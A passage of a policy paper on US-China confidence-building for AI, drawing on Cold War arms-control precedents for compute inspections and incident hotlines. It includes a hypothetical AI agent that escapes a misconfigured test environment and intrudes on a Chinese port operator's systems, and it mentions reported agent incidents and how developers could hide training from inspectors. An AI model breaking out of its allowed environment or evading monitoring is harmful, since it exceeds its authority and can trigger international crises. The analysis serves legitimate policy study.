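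Repeating parts of the training run takes a lot of computing. If the developer saves a copy every six minutes, the 29-day run has 6,960 segments of 10,000 chip-hours each. A set of 1,000 chips needs ten hours to repeat one segment, so it can finish four during a 48-hour inspection. If a tenth of the record is false, checking four random segments will reveal this only about a third of the time (1 − 0.9^4 = 0.34). With all 100,000 chips, the inspectors could repeat 480 segments and would almost certainly detect the falsification, but the data centre could do nothing else for two days. A neutral computing centre could continue the checks after the inspectors left. This would remove the time pressure, but the company would have to send out parts of an unfinished model and the data that trained it.

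Inspection would also be technically difficult. Repeating a calculation on thousands of chips does not always give exactly the same result, so the parties would have to decide how much difference to tolerate, and a cheat could try to hide violations within that tolerance. A genuine record of one run also does not rule out others, so the owner would have to account for all the chips' time. In 29 days, 100,000 chips provide about 70 million chip-hours. If the announced run used 50 million, inspectors would have to ask about the other 20 million, and the answer may involve thousands of private customers.

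Chips that sign their own activity reports would save much of this work. But Chinese officials might suspect that an American chip contained a hidden way to spy on its owner or switch it off, and American officials would have similar concerns about a Chinese one. Each side would want its experts to take samples apart, and no design has yet passed such an examination.

### Warheads as a precedent

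The 1987 INF Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range, offers some help with secrecy. Kokeyev and Androsov report that during the talks the Americans opposed verifying the destruction of the warheads, partly because an inspector who opened a warhead's container would see its design, which was among the best-guarded secrets either side had. The file of numbers that makes up an AI model is a similar secret, but a thief can also copy it and leave the original in place.

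The negotiators found ways to check what mattered about missiles from outside. Kokeyev and Androsov describe one, which was to count every missile canister as a missile unless its owner could prove it was empty. An AI agreement could treat data centres the same way, assuming that every large site was training a model at full capacity unless its owner showed otherwise. Inspectors would not have to prove anything, and an owner who wanted a site left out of the count would have a reason to open its records.

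The same treaty also made satellites more useful. Some permitted Soviet missiles looked like banned ones, so up to six times a year a side could ask for the permitted missiles at a base to be left uncovered until 12 hours after the request. A data-centre owner could switch off a named hall for an hour while a rival's satellite measured the change in heat from the cooling equipment. This would help confirm how much computing power the hall contained, though not what it had been used for.

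INF is also the better precedent for inspections on American soil, which lay outside Stockholm's zone. Soviet inspectors entered through Washington and San Francisco. They could visit only sites on an agreed list, whereas Stockholm let a government name any suitable area in Europe. An AI agreement would probably have to begin with a list of declared data centres. That would be easier to accept, but governments would have to rely on satellites and informants to find undeclared ones.

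### Four people at a data centre

Suppose a Stockholm team inspects the division from the earlier example, which has 18,000 troops and 320 tanks in an area of 2,000 square kilometres. A helicopter flying at 150 kilometres an hour, with a clear view of a strip two kilometres wide, can cover the area in under seven hours. By the first evening, the two inspectors in the air know where the main groups of tanks are. The other two drive to several of these groups, count the tanks, take photographs and talk to officers. On the second day, both pairs go back to see what has moved. The team can tell 320 tanks from 900, and an exercise from a force that is loading live ammunition, though it will not get an exact total.

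Suppose four inspectors visit a data centre with 100,000 chips. If each rack holds 72, there are about 1,400 racks, and two inspectors can walk past all of them in an afternoon. The team can also read the electricity meters, check 300 serial numbers and interview the managers. By the second morning they know with some confidence how much computing power the site has. They still don't know what it is used for, because a rack that trains a model to find flaws in enemy software looks the same as one that answers students' homework questions.

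| | Tank exercise | Data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Seen by satellite beforehand | Tanks, camps, supply convoys, movement | Buildings, power lines, cooling equipment, heat |
| Established in 48 hours | Rough size of the force, its position and what it is practising | Number of chips, power use, whether the chips match a register |
| Hidden from the team | Orders, the inside of vehicles | The computation, the model, the customers' data |
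| What the host can change in 41 hours | Little without visible traffic | The work on every chip |
| Seen by satellite afterwards | Whether the units go home | Whether the building still uses power |

The problem in the fourth row is the most serious. A developer with something to hide can save an unfinished model, remove it from the chips and load harmless work long before the inspectors arrive. Faster entry would not solve this, because the change takes minutes. The evidence has to be recorded before anyone asks for it, in a log that the owner cannot rewrite.

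Stockholm's rule letting hosts close "sensitive points" to inspectors would also work badly for data centres. An army could fence off its signals truck and still show inspectors a division. But in a data centre, nearly everything that distinguishes one activity from another is sensitive, so a host could apply the rule in good faith and leave inspectors with access only to things like the cooling system.

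Time and staff would also be short. METR's review at Anthropic took roughly 1,100 working hours, with a cooperative host. Four inspectors working around the clock for two days would have 192 hours.

A short visit could still settle some useful questions. Satellite images may show a huge new building with its own power station, and a worried government may assume that it holds a million chips. If inspectors find 60,000 chips and a lot of empty floor, they remove a reason to panic without seeing any software. They could do the same at a site whose owner says it is closed or unfinished. These are questions about size, which the Stockholm inspectors were also good at answering.

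Anything more would require leaving instruments behind after the inspectors left. Kokeyev and Androsov suggested automatic transmitters and sensors for the next round of European measures. The Soviet Union let American scientists install seismic equipment near its nuclear test site at Semipalatinsk, and the American and Soviet governments ran a joint experiment at their test sites while still negotiating better verification. American and Chinese engineers could begin with a joint experiment on one small cluster of older chips that runs nothing secret, in which each side tries to cheat the other's monitoring.

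In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This goal is more ambitious than confidence-building, because a government that slows down because of a rival's promise loses a great deal if the rival is lying. President Reagan made the same distinction in 1986. His statement on the Stockholm agreement (Reagan Library, 1986) welcomed the inspections but called them "very different" from those the United States would require for cuts in forces.

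## Warning a rival of an AI incident

The Helsinki and Stockholm documents cover planned activities and do not require governments to report accidents. A government that reports a malfunction has to admit its own failure quickly, before it fully understands what happened.

In December 1984, during the first year of the Stockholm conference, a Soviet target missile fired over the Barents Sea went off course, crossed northern Norway and crashed in Finland. Moscow explained and apologised about a week later. No CSCE measure obliged it to do so, and the Stockholm Document, agreed in 1986, would not have either. That document entitles a state to clarification only about how another state is applying the agreed measures. Norway could have invoked it over unannounced activity by a division, but not over a stray missile.

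### Where the duty comes from

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War in September 1971. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The side that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless or destroy it. Each side also had to notify the other if its missile-warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if there were signs of interference with those systems, but only if these events could lead to war.

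Each side therefore had to notify the other only if an event was dangerous in itself and could also lead to war. The second condition excluded minor accidents, but it left the judgement to the government with the most reason to keep quiet. Under a looser article on other unexplained nuclear incidents, either side could offer or request information, but neither had to answer a request.

The two governments were to send urgent messages over their direct link, which they had set up in 1963 because messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. The link carried text rather than speech, so each side had a written record and time to translate it, and did not have to interpret a foreign leader's tone of voice.

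The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 took a different approach. US and Soviet ships had been shadowing each other at close range and sometimes colliding. The agreement barred captains from actions such as aiming guns at the other side's ships in a mock attack. It also required the two navies to exchange information about collisions and other incidents through naval attachés, and to meet every year to review how the rules were working. It set no deadline for sharing this information, because the exchange was mainly meant to resolve past collisions and prevent more of them.

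Neither agreement covered civilian accidents. After the reactor explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union announced nothing until the evening of 28 April, after Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a state to report an accident that may release significant radiation across a border. The state must give the time, place and nature of the accident, its likely cause and the protective measures taken. The convention is a closer precedent for an accident at an AI company than anything in the CSCE texts, because it makes a government responsible for reporting accidents even at plants run by private companies under its jurisdiction.

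Europe's military rules caught up in 1990. The Vienna Document asks states to report and clarify "hazardous incidents of a military nature", a term it does not define. Each state names a contact point. After an incident, the state whose forces are involved "should" send the others what information it has without delay, and any state affected may ask for clarification, which it is supposed to receive promptly. The states also created a communications network between their capitals that can take written messages at any hour, whereas Stockholm had relied on ordinary diplomatic channels. (A separate procedure for unusual military movements gives a government 48 hours to answer a question about them.)

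### A drone on the wrong side of the border

Miotto applies the hazardous-incident rules to a drone whose AI navigation fails and takes it across a border. Suppose it loses its satellite signal at 14:00, mistakes one river for another and crashes 12 kilometres inside the neighbouring state at 14:20. The operators know they have lost the drone, but they don't know why.

Under the Vienna Document, their government's contact point would send a message over the network. It could report, for example, that an unarmed surveillance drone had crossed the border without orders, probably because of a navigation fault. The neighbour could then ask where the drone had been going and whether others of the same type were still flying. Later, the two governments could discuss the incident at the OSCE in Vienna.

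The rule works here without any definition of AI. The incident is reportable because a military aircraft has crossed a border by accident, whether or not the software was intelligent and whatever went wrong inside it. The neighbour also has the wreck, so it can check whether the drone carried a weapon or a camera. If it found a warhead in a drone that the sender had reported as unarmed, the sender would have to explain the discrepancy.

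The neighbour cannot easily check the claim that nobody ordered the flight. A human pilot could be questioned, but a navigation program may leave only a log that the drone operator's engineers know how to read. A government that wanted to be believed could ground its other drones of that type for a few days, which its neighbour could observe. This would be more convincing than further explanation because the government would lose the use of those drones.

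The rule has two limits that matter for AI. It applies only in Europe and the other areas the Vienna Document covers, so it does not bind China. It also applies only to military incidents. If a company's AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own using tools such as a web browser) broke into a foreign hospital's computers, the rule would not require anyone to report it.

### What the AI proposals would add

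Ruhl's proposal for an AI incidents hotline is the closest to the 1971 agreement, and Shoker and colleagues include hotlines and the sharing of incident reports among their possible measures. Hotlines are meant for the hours after an incident. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a regular meeting between officials. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea and in the air. They conclude from such precedents that the two governments can sustain a dialogue if the meetings are regular, keep to a narrow subject and offer each side something it wants.

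Each arrangement makes up for a weakness in the other. An official who receives an alert about "loss of control" needs to know already what the sender means by it, and the two sides can settle that in meetings. But a meeting three months away is no help during an incident. Meetings can also stop easily. China suspended the maritime talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024.

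In early October 2026, Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued in the commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that an oral agreement would not be enough. It said China and the United States should decide which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share and what happens if a side does not report. They should also agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. Without reports, it argued, nobody can build up a record of cases and learn from it.

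The demand for consequences goes further than any of the precedents. The 1971 agreement and the Vienna Document contain no penalty for failing to notify, and a penalty could backfire, because a government that missed the deadline would have a reason to hide the incident. Still, a Chinese state-media account is calling for firmer duties than the American-Soviet model contained, although it proposes no number of hours and no definition.

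Chinese scholars have mostly argued for starting small. Tsinghua CISS, an international security centre in Beijing, considers misuse by people outside government the most promising first subject, and suggests confidence-building measures to reduce cyber incidents that involve AI. Another paper from the centre warns that where mistrust is already deep, each side could easily take such an incident for deliberate escalation. In a round-up of Chinese views by the newsletter aisafetychina, one scholar calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and lists incident communication among the narrow measures that might work. American writers largely agree. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* would postpone red lines and limits on releasing models until confidence-building has restored a minimum of trust.

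The technical side of a hotline gets less attention, although an AI incident might disrupt the network that has to carry the warning. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has worked on a similar problem for nuclear-armed states through CATALINK, a design for a crisis line that would keep working when ordinary communications fail. An AI channel could start with something much simpler, such as two staffed offices, an encrypted text link and a backup telephone number.

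### From Geneva to the Washington summit

American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a National Security Council official and a State Department envoy led the American side, and the foreign ministry's North American department led the Chinese side. The channel lapsed after the administration changed in Washington, mainly because of who had staffed it.

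Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirming that the two leaders agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

Four months later, on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a more specific proposal to Chinese trade negotiators in Manhattan, an incident alert system, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The talks did not cover American controls on chip exports, and Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal. The next day, however, Bessent told CNBC that both sides had already agreed to a hotline or "incident line" and would continue the talks in Shenzhen in about two months, according to ifeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). China's commerce ministry then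 described the New York session as the two countries' first dialogue on AI and placed it under the existing trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. That description either leaves out the 2024 Geneva meeting or treats it as part of a different series.

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account of the results in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The two texts agree on the substance but differ in wording.

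| | White House | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text does not use it. To most people in the field, superintelligence means a system far more capable than any human. A lawyer who read the American text in that sense could conclude that a stray drone was not an "SI incident" and that nobody needed to report it. The difference in wording is harmless as long as both governments treat "super intelligence" and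 "AI" as synonyms, and they could easily add a sentence saying so.

According to the Chinese text, the two countries' armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". An accident with a military drone might fall under that memorandum, the AI channel or both, and neither responsible office may call if each assumes the other will.

Two days before Bessent's proposal, CNN reported a case that seemed to show why a channel was needed. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, retells the story. In the spring of 2026, during the conflict with Iran, an American military analyst used an AI chatbot to process intelligence on a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled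 to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN relied on four sources, the Pentagon declined to comment, and the Chinese foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter. The Huxiu article infers a link between the case and the channel from the order of the dates, but neither government has confirmed one.

If the account is accurate, a channel would have done little to prevent the boarding. The Americans did not know the report was false, so they had no malfunction to announce. They could have asked Beijing what the ship was carrying, but that would have warned a suspected smuggler. A careful colleague stopped the operation. Otherwise, the channel would have become useful an hour later, when Washington had to explain why armed men were on a Chinese ship.

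### The exchange due in November

Chinese officials disclosed little about the dialogue during the autumn. On 8 October a reporter asked the foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman referred the question to the "competent department" without naming it, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

In New York on 10 November, before travelling to China, Bessent said he expected the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue, which was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He hoped the two sides would compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep them under human control. He said of the alert channel only that they had agreed to establish it. Trump had said in September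 that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted the United States to keep its lead.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that they had agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. On his return, Bessent announced an understanding that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he referred first to "any military decisions" and later to major military operations. The narrower version would exclude routine drone patrols, where an accident seems most likely.

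It is unclear whether the AI dialogue itself met. Bessent's reported remarks after Shenzhen mentioned neither a session nor the incident channel. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. The leaders' meeting may have taken its place, or officials may have met quietly. Either way, the public record for November contains a statement of principle about human control but no procedure for reporting an incident. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

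### What the channel still lacks

Lonergan counts the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, but by the standard of the earlier agreements they are so far only a promise of such measures.

| | 1971 nuclear agreement | 1972 naval agreement | Vienna Document | 2026 AI channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Possible nuclear detonation that could lead to war | Collisions, damage and other incidents at sea | "Hazardous incidents", undefined | "AI incidents" or "SI incidents", undefined |
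| Staffing | The leaders' direct link | Naval attachés | A named contact point in each state | Not published |
| Content | Not listed | "Appropriate information" | Whatever the state knows | Not published |
| Deadline | Immediately | None | Without delay | Not published |
| Duty to answer | None, but either side may ask | None | Prompt reply to questions | Not published |
| Review | Consultations | Yearly meeting | Yearly assessment | Perhaps the dialogue |

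The earlier agreements also left gaps. The 1971 text, for example, did not list what a notification should contain. But everyone knew what a nuclear detonation was, and the link already existed and was staffed at both ends. The two governments have less shared understanding of AI to rely on. Berkowitz noted in September that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Huxiu identifies a deeper dispute over who decides whether a threat is serious, because Beijing does not want Washington to set the threshold alone.

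Setting the threshold is urgent because there are so many incidents. Huxiu cites CLTR, a British research organisation, which counted 1,664 cases of AI systems out of control up to August 2026, including 306 in July, or about ten a day. If the two governments reported every case, officials would soon stop reading the messages and might see a serious warning too late. If only one case in a hundred were serious enough to report, the governments would exchange about three messages a month, which two small offices could handle.

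They could borrow the structure of the 1971 trigger and require a warning when two conditions hold: an AI system has done something its operator did not intend, and the effects have reached the other country, or may soon, in a way its government could take for a deliberate act. An agent that deleted its own company's files would not meet the second condition, but one that entered a foreign power company's network would meet both, even if it did no damage. This definition would miss the cargo ship case, in which people deliberately ordered the boarding based on false information from an AI system. The parties could cover such cases by adding military operations based on an AI error to the definition, although they would learn of the error only afterwards.

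Staffing is the easiest gap to close and may be the most important. The US treasury secretary has led the American side of the talks, and China treated the first session as part of the trade negotiations. Trade officials can set up a channel, but they are an odd choice to staff it around the clock, and their ministries don't run the armed forces or the agencies that investigate hacking. The Geneva precedent suggests giving the job to career officials in a permanent office. Keeping the channel under the trade talks is also risky because the tariff truce is still being negotiated. If the truce fails, the AI channel could fail with it, during the kind of tense period it is meant for.

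A line also needs someone willing to answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the line was working. In talks about ships and aircraft, Chinese officers have sometimes argued that good crisis communications make it safer for American forces to operate near China's coast, and so encourage them to do it. The same objection could apply to AI, because a government that can explain away every escaped agent may become less careful about preventing escapes.

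A duty to acknowledge messages would partly solve this problem. The receiving office would have to confirm within, say, an hour that it had understood the warning and passed it on, but it would not have to accept the explanation or promise restraint. Because the confirmation concedes nothing, an angry government could send it more easily than it could have a minister take a call. The two offices could also exchange a test message every day, as operators of crisis lines usually do, so that a missing acknowledgment would be easy to notice.

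The yearly naval meetings could be a model for review. Officials could go through the past year's messages, including those that turned out to be trivial, and adjust the threshold. The dialogue could do this if it meets regularly and includes people who know the cases. It would also need a rule that neither side publishes what the other has reported, because governments will report very little if they expect their reports to become public.

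### One message, worked through

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent by asking it to find flaws in a copy of port-management software. The agent is supposed to work on isolated machines, but a wrong setting leaves them connected to the internet. The agent finds the same software running at a port operator in Ningbo, China, and breaks in. This scenario is plausible, since Huxiu's examples of recent incidents include an AI agent that attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

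| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | The agent enters the port operator's system |
| 05:00 | The company's monitoring raises an alarm, and staff stop the agent 20 minutes later |
| 07:00 | Port staff find two accounts that nobody recognises |
| 09:00 | After consulting its lawyers, the company tells the US government |
| 10:00 | Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to American addresses |
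| 13:00 | Washington sends a warning through the channel |

For three hours, from 10:00 to 13:00, Beijing has evidence of an American intrusion at a major port and no explanation. The message was late because the company took four hours to tell its government and the government took four more to decide what to write, not because the line was slow. If a law required the company to report within an hour of the alarm, and the agreement required Washington to send a first notice within another hour, the message would arrive by 07:00, when the port staff found the accounts.

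That first notice has to be short, and every line of it gives something away.

| What the message contains | What it reveals | What it might prevent |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent run by an American company entered the port operator's system at 02:00 | The company failed to contain its agent | A search for a military or intelligence unit |
| It acted outside its instructions, and no government body directed it | Nothing that Beijing can check at once | Retaliation for an order that nobody gave |
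| It created two accounts, named here, and copied one file | How closely the company records its agents' actions | A shutdown of the whole port while staff look for damage |
| It used a flaw in the login page, described here | A way into every port that runs the same software | A second intrusion by someone else |
| The company stopped it at 05:20 but does not know whether it reached other systems | The limits of the company's monitoring | An accusation of lying if investigators find more |
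| The next message will follow at 10:00, and this officer is on duty until then | Very little | Several hours of guessing |

The message leaves out the model's name, the instructions it received and how well it did on the rest of the test. The Chinese government would like to know these details because they would help it judge whether American AI agents could be used to do the same to other ports deliberately. The US government has good reasons to withhold them, and the port's operators can repair their system without them.

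The second line matters most but is also the weakest, because an intelligence agency caught exploring a Chinese port could blame a runaway agent. Port staff can check the rest of the message against their own records to see whether the intruder arrived at 02:00, created two accounts and went quiet at 05:20. If they find a third account or a login at 06:00, the explanation starts to look false. Even if everything matches, the intrusion may not have been an accident, since a competent spy could also write an accurate message. But the spy would have had to give up the accounts and the flaw for very little gain.

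Whether to send a warning depends heavily on whether the victim has noticed the intrusion. In this example port staff find the accounts at 07:00, so Washington loses little by admitting to something Beijing is about to discover. If nobody in Ningbo had seen anything, the message would give Beijing grounds for complaint and reveal a flaw it didn't know about. Lawyers would advise the company to keep quiet, and American intelligence agencies might prefer to save the flaw for their own use. The government would have to weigh this against the chance that the port finds the accounts six months later, during a crisis, and nobody believes the intrusion was an accident.

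## Evasion, breach and refusal

A government can agree to a rule on openness and still keep secrets by leaving important facts out of a notice, planning its activities to fit an exception in the text, or declining to answer questions. The Soviet Union and Russia have done all three since 1981.

### Zapad-81

In 1980 the independent trade union Solidarity began to challenge Poland's Communist government, and Moscow prepared to intervene but did not do so. A CIA (1983) report describes Soyuz-80, an exercise due to begin on 9 December 1980, as cover for sending 15 Warsaw Pact divisions into Poland. The planners expected to use the Helsinki notification rules as part of the cover. A letter in the University of Maryland Digital Archive (1980) records Marshal Ogarkov's view that the allies would probably announce the action in accordance with the Final Act, though with less than 21 days' notice.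 The short notice might still have complied, because the Final Act allowed it for exercises arranged late.

Nine months later the Soviet army held the Zapad-81 exercise in the Baltic Sea and in the Baltic and Byelorussian military districts, next to Poland. The Soviet government announced it on 14 August, 21 days before it began on 4 September. According to NATO's *Report on the Implementation of the Final Act of the CSCE* (1981), the notice left out troop numbers and unit types. Western diplomats asked the foreign and defence ministries in Moscow for these details but did not get them. The British government told parliament that Soviet press reports suggested about 100,000 troops took part, and that the Soviet government had invited no observers (Hansard (1982)).

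Moscow was free to keep observers away, because the Final Act left invitations to the host. Omitting troop numbers from the notice for Zapad-81 was a breach, because the Final Act listed the strength of the forces among the contents of a notice. It was also a change from earlier practice. NATO's 1979 study had found that the Warsaw Pact kept strictly to the letter of the rules but gave little detail. Unredacted (2014), the blog of the National Security Archive in Washington, describes a 1977 paper in which the State Department almost complained about the Soviet Union's "vigorous approach" to notification, which NATO was not matching. In 1980 the Warsaw Pact's notices were vague about areas and units, but NATO (1980) could still report approximate troop numbers for both of that year's large manoeuvres in East Germany. Anyone who compared those notices with the one for Zapad-81 could see that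 Moscow was withholding a figure it used to give.

The Soviet Union was probably not trying to hide the exercise's size, because its own newspapers were reporting on it. In its 1981 report, NATO accused the Soviet Union of implicitly threatening force to influence events in Poland. A huge exercise that foreigners could read about but not measure may have served that purpose better than one described in full.

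Western governments responded with questions and later with a formal complaint. In January 1984 the United States published a finding that the inadequate notice had violated a "political commitment" (Reagan Library (1984)). In the same document, it accused Moscow of breaking legal obligations under several treaties, but the Final Act was not a treaty. President Reagan promised to keep raising such cases through diplomatic channels and to continue observing American commitments. Moscow faced no other penalty. But the Stockholm conference, which had opened six days before the finding appeared, went on to agree a much longer list of what a notice must contain.

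By then the Soviet Union was again giving proper notice. Hansard (1984) records two Soviet exercises, of 26,000 and 23,000 troops, both announced 21 days ahead. Moscow invited observers to the smaller one, although the Final Act did not call for notice of an exercise that size.

Zapad-81 did not lead to an invasion either; the Polish government itself imposed martial law in December 1981. A government that had taken the missing figures as proof of an imminent attack would have been wrong, though it could rightly have seen them as pressure on Poland.

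### Alerts without warning

The Stockholm rules were harder to break unnoticed, but they contained a major exception. If the troops had no advance warning of an alert, the state had to give notice only when the alert began. The paragraph of the CSCE text that grants this exception does not limit the size or frequency of such alerts. Western governments had wanted these alerts too, so the exception was not a Soviet trick.

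The Vienna Document kept the exception, and Russia used it heavily after President Putin ordered an increase in military readiness in 2013. Chief of the General Staff General Gerasimov reported 24 large no-notice exercises by November 2017, according to an article published by NATO (2017). They involved tens of thousands of troops, and some reportedly about 150,000. One in March 2015 began as a crisis in the Baltic and Barents Sea regions and soon extended to the whole country. According to the article, Russia also used such an exercise to mask troop movements at the start of its intervention in Ukraine in 2014.

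A genuine alert has to surprise the troops, and it would be hard to tell foreign governments six weeks ahead without the soldiers finding out. But the general staff knows about the alert before the troops do, and the exception to advance notice lets it keep its plans from other governments too. Outsiders cannot tell whether a general called out 100,000 soldiers to test them or to move them to a border.

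A state can close much of this gap without changing the text. *Security Index* (2022), from the Russian research centre PIR Center, suggested that Moscow could be more open about its unannounced readiness checks and hold major exercises with full observation. In February 2025 Belarus voluntarily told the other states the aims, timing and number of participants of a snap exercise already under way, according to BelTA's *Belarus notifies states parties to Vienna Document* (2025).

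### One exercise declared as several

A second gap comes from the words "single activity". Only troops under one operational command count together. If a general staff divides 60,000 troops among several exercises with separate names and commanders, each may fall below the threshold of 13,000. A notice has to state how an exercise relates to other notifiable activities, but no notice is required if every exercise is below the threshold.

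NATO's article accuses Russia of dividing its exercises in this way in the districts that the Vienna Document covers. For Zapad-2017, Moscow announced 250 tanks and 12,700 troops, including 10,200 in Belarus, all slightly below the thresholds. Russia sent no notice of its own, saying that very few of the troops would exercise on Russian soil. Foreign analysts estimated that 60,000 to 70,000 troops took part, about 12,000 of them in Belarus. By these estimates, the number announced for Belarus was only somewhat low, and most of the undeclared troops were in Russia.

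During the same week, other Russian forces held air-defence, naval and missile exercises across the country. NATO considered them all parts of one strategic exercise. Afterwards the commander of the Russian army, General Salyukov, told the news agency TASS that the army had shown only part of the exercise and that it had taken place on many ranges.

Four years later, Russia made little effort to hide the total. A US Congressional Research Service report held by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) records that Belarus declared 12,800 troops for its part of Zapad-2021, while the Russian defence ministry announced 200,000 for the whole exercise. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Zapad 2017 vs Zapad 2021* notes that, by Gerasimov's account, 20,000 troops exercised at the Mulino training ground alone on 13 September. The Vienna Document requires states to invite observers to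 exercises of at least 13,000 troops, down from 17,000 under Stockholm. NATO said Russia had not invited it to send observers (The Moscow Times (2021)).

| Exercise | Declared | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| Zapad-2009 | 11,900 | 13,000 (NATO) |
| Zapad-2013 | 11,920 | 90,000 (NATO) |
| Zapad-2017 | 12,700 | 60,000 to 70,000 (NATO); 100,000 (Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service) |
| Zapad-2021 | 12,800, for Belarus only | 200,000, announced by Russia |

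The outside estimates come from governments and analysts who distrust Russia, and for 2017 they differ by up to 40,000 troops. Moscow used this uncertainty, arguing that later, lower estimates showed the alarm had been exaggerated. NATO replied that nobody should have had to estimate the size of the exercise.

The declared figures are suspicious even without the estimates. All four are within 1,100 troops of the threshold. The calendar for 1989, when Moscow wanted credit for openness, listed at least seven Warsaw Pact exercises just above the same threshold. Russia also declared much larger numbers for exercises in regions that NATO describes as outside the Vienna Document's area, including 100,000 troops for Vostok 2014. NATO officials told War on the Rocks that Russia had declared every exercise since 1991 to be below 13,000 troops, but they must have meant every exercise inside that area.

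Shortly before its 2008 war with Georgia, Russia announced 8,000 troops for Kavkaz, an exercise near the Georgian border that ended on 2 August. A Russian general, Yuri Netkachev, told a newspaper that officials had understated the figure to avoid inviting foreign observers. The troops stayed at the border after the exercise, and on 7 August a force of about 40,000 began operations in Georgia.

### Requests for an explanation

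The Vienna Document has a procedure for unannounced military activities. A government worried by unusual and unscheduled movements of forces outside their normal peacetime locations can ask the state responsible to explain them, and that state must reply within 48 hours. If the government isn't satisfied, it can request a meeting with the other state, which third states may join, and then a meeting of all the participating states. A state that wants to calm its neighbours can also invite them to visit the area.

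This procedure has existed since 1990, and Russia was not the first state to frustrate it. Belarus used it in 1999, when NATO was bombing Yugoslavia, and several governments ignored its requests, according to the Belarusian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the delegation of Belarus* (2022). The statement argues that the procedure has never restored trust.

Ukraine invoked the Vienna Document's risk reduction measure in 2014 and again in April 2021, when Russian troops massed near its border. Russia replied on 9 April 2021 that it was not conducting any significant military activity that the document required it to report. Most of the troops then went home, but Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Triggers Risk Reduction Measure Through OSCE* reports that much of their equipment stayed near the border, and troops began to gather again in November.

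On 11 February 2022 Ukraine sent a new request. Two days later its foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, announced that Russia had missed the deadline, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine calls for urgent OSCE meeting after Russia ignores Kyiv request*. Russia formally replied on 14 February, repeating its answer from 2021, and then refused to attend any meetings (Interfax's *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum*). Konstantin Gavrilov, who led Russia's delegation to the arms control talks in Vienna, told TASS that the troops were moving as part of regular combat training.

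This did not answer Ukraine's question. The procedure covers unusual and militarily significant activity, even when it is too small to require announcement. In any case, Ukraine estimated that Russia had at least 126,500 troops and more than 1,800 tanks near the Ukrainian border and in occupied Crimea, nearly ten times the troop threshold and six times the tank threshold. At the OSCE's *85th (Special) Joint Meeting* (2022) on 18 February, Sweden's delegation argued that a state receiving a request has no right to decide whether the other state's concern is justified and must try in good faith to clarify the situation.

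Russia was absent from that meeting and from consultations a few days earlier, which 44 states attended. The United States estimated that Russia had between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel in and near Ukraine, up from about 100,000 on 30 January. The new estimate included internal security units and Russian-led forces in eastern Ukraine. On 15 February, American diplomats had asked in writing which units were taking part, when they would return to base and whether Russia intended an amphibious landing, but they received no answers.

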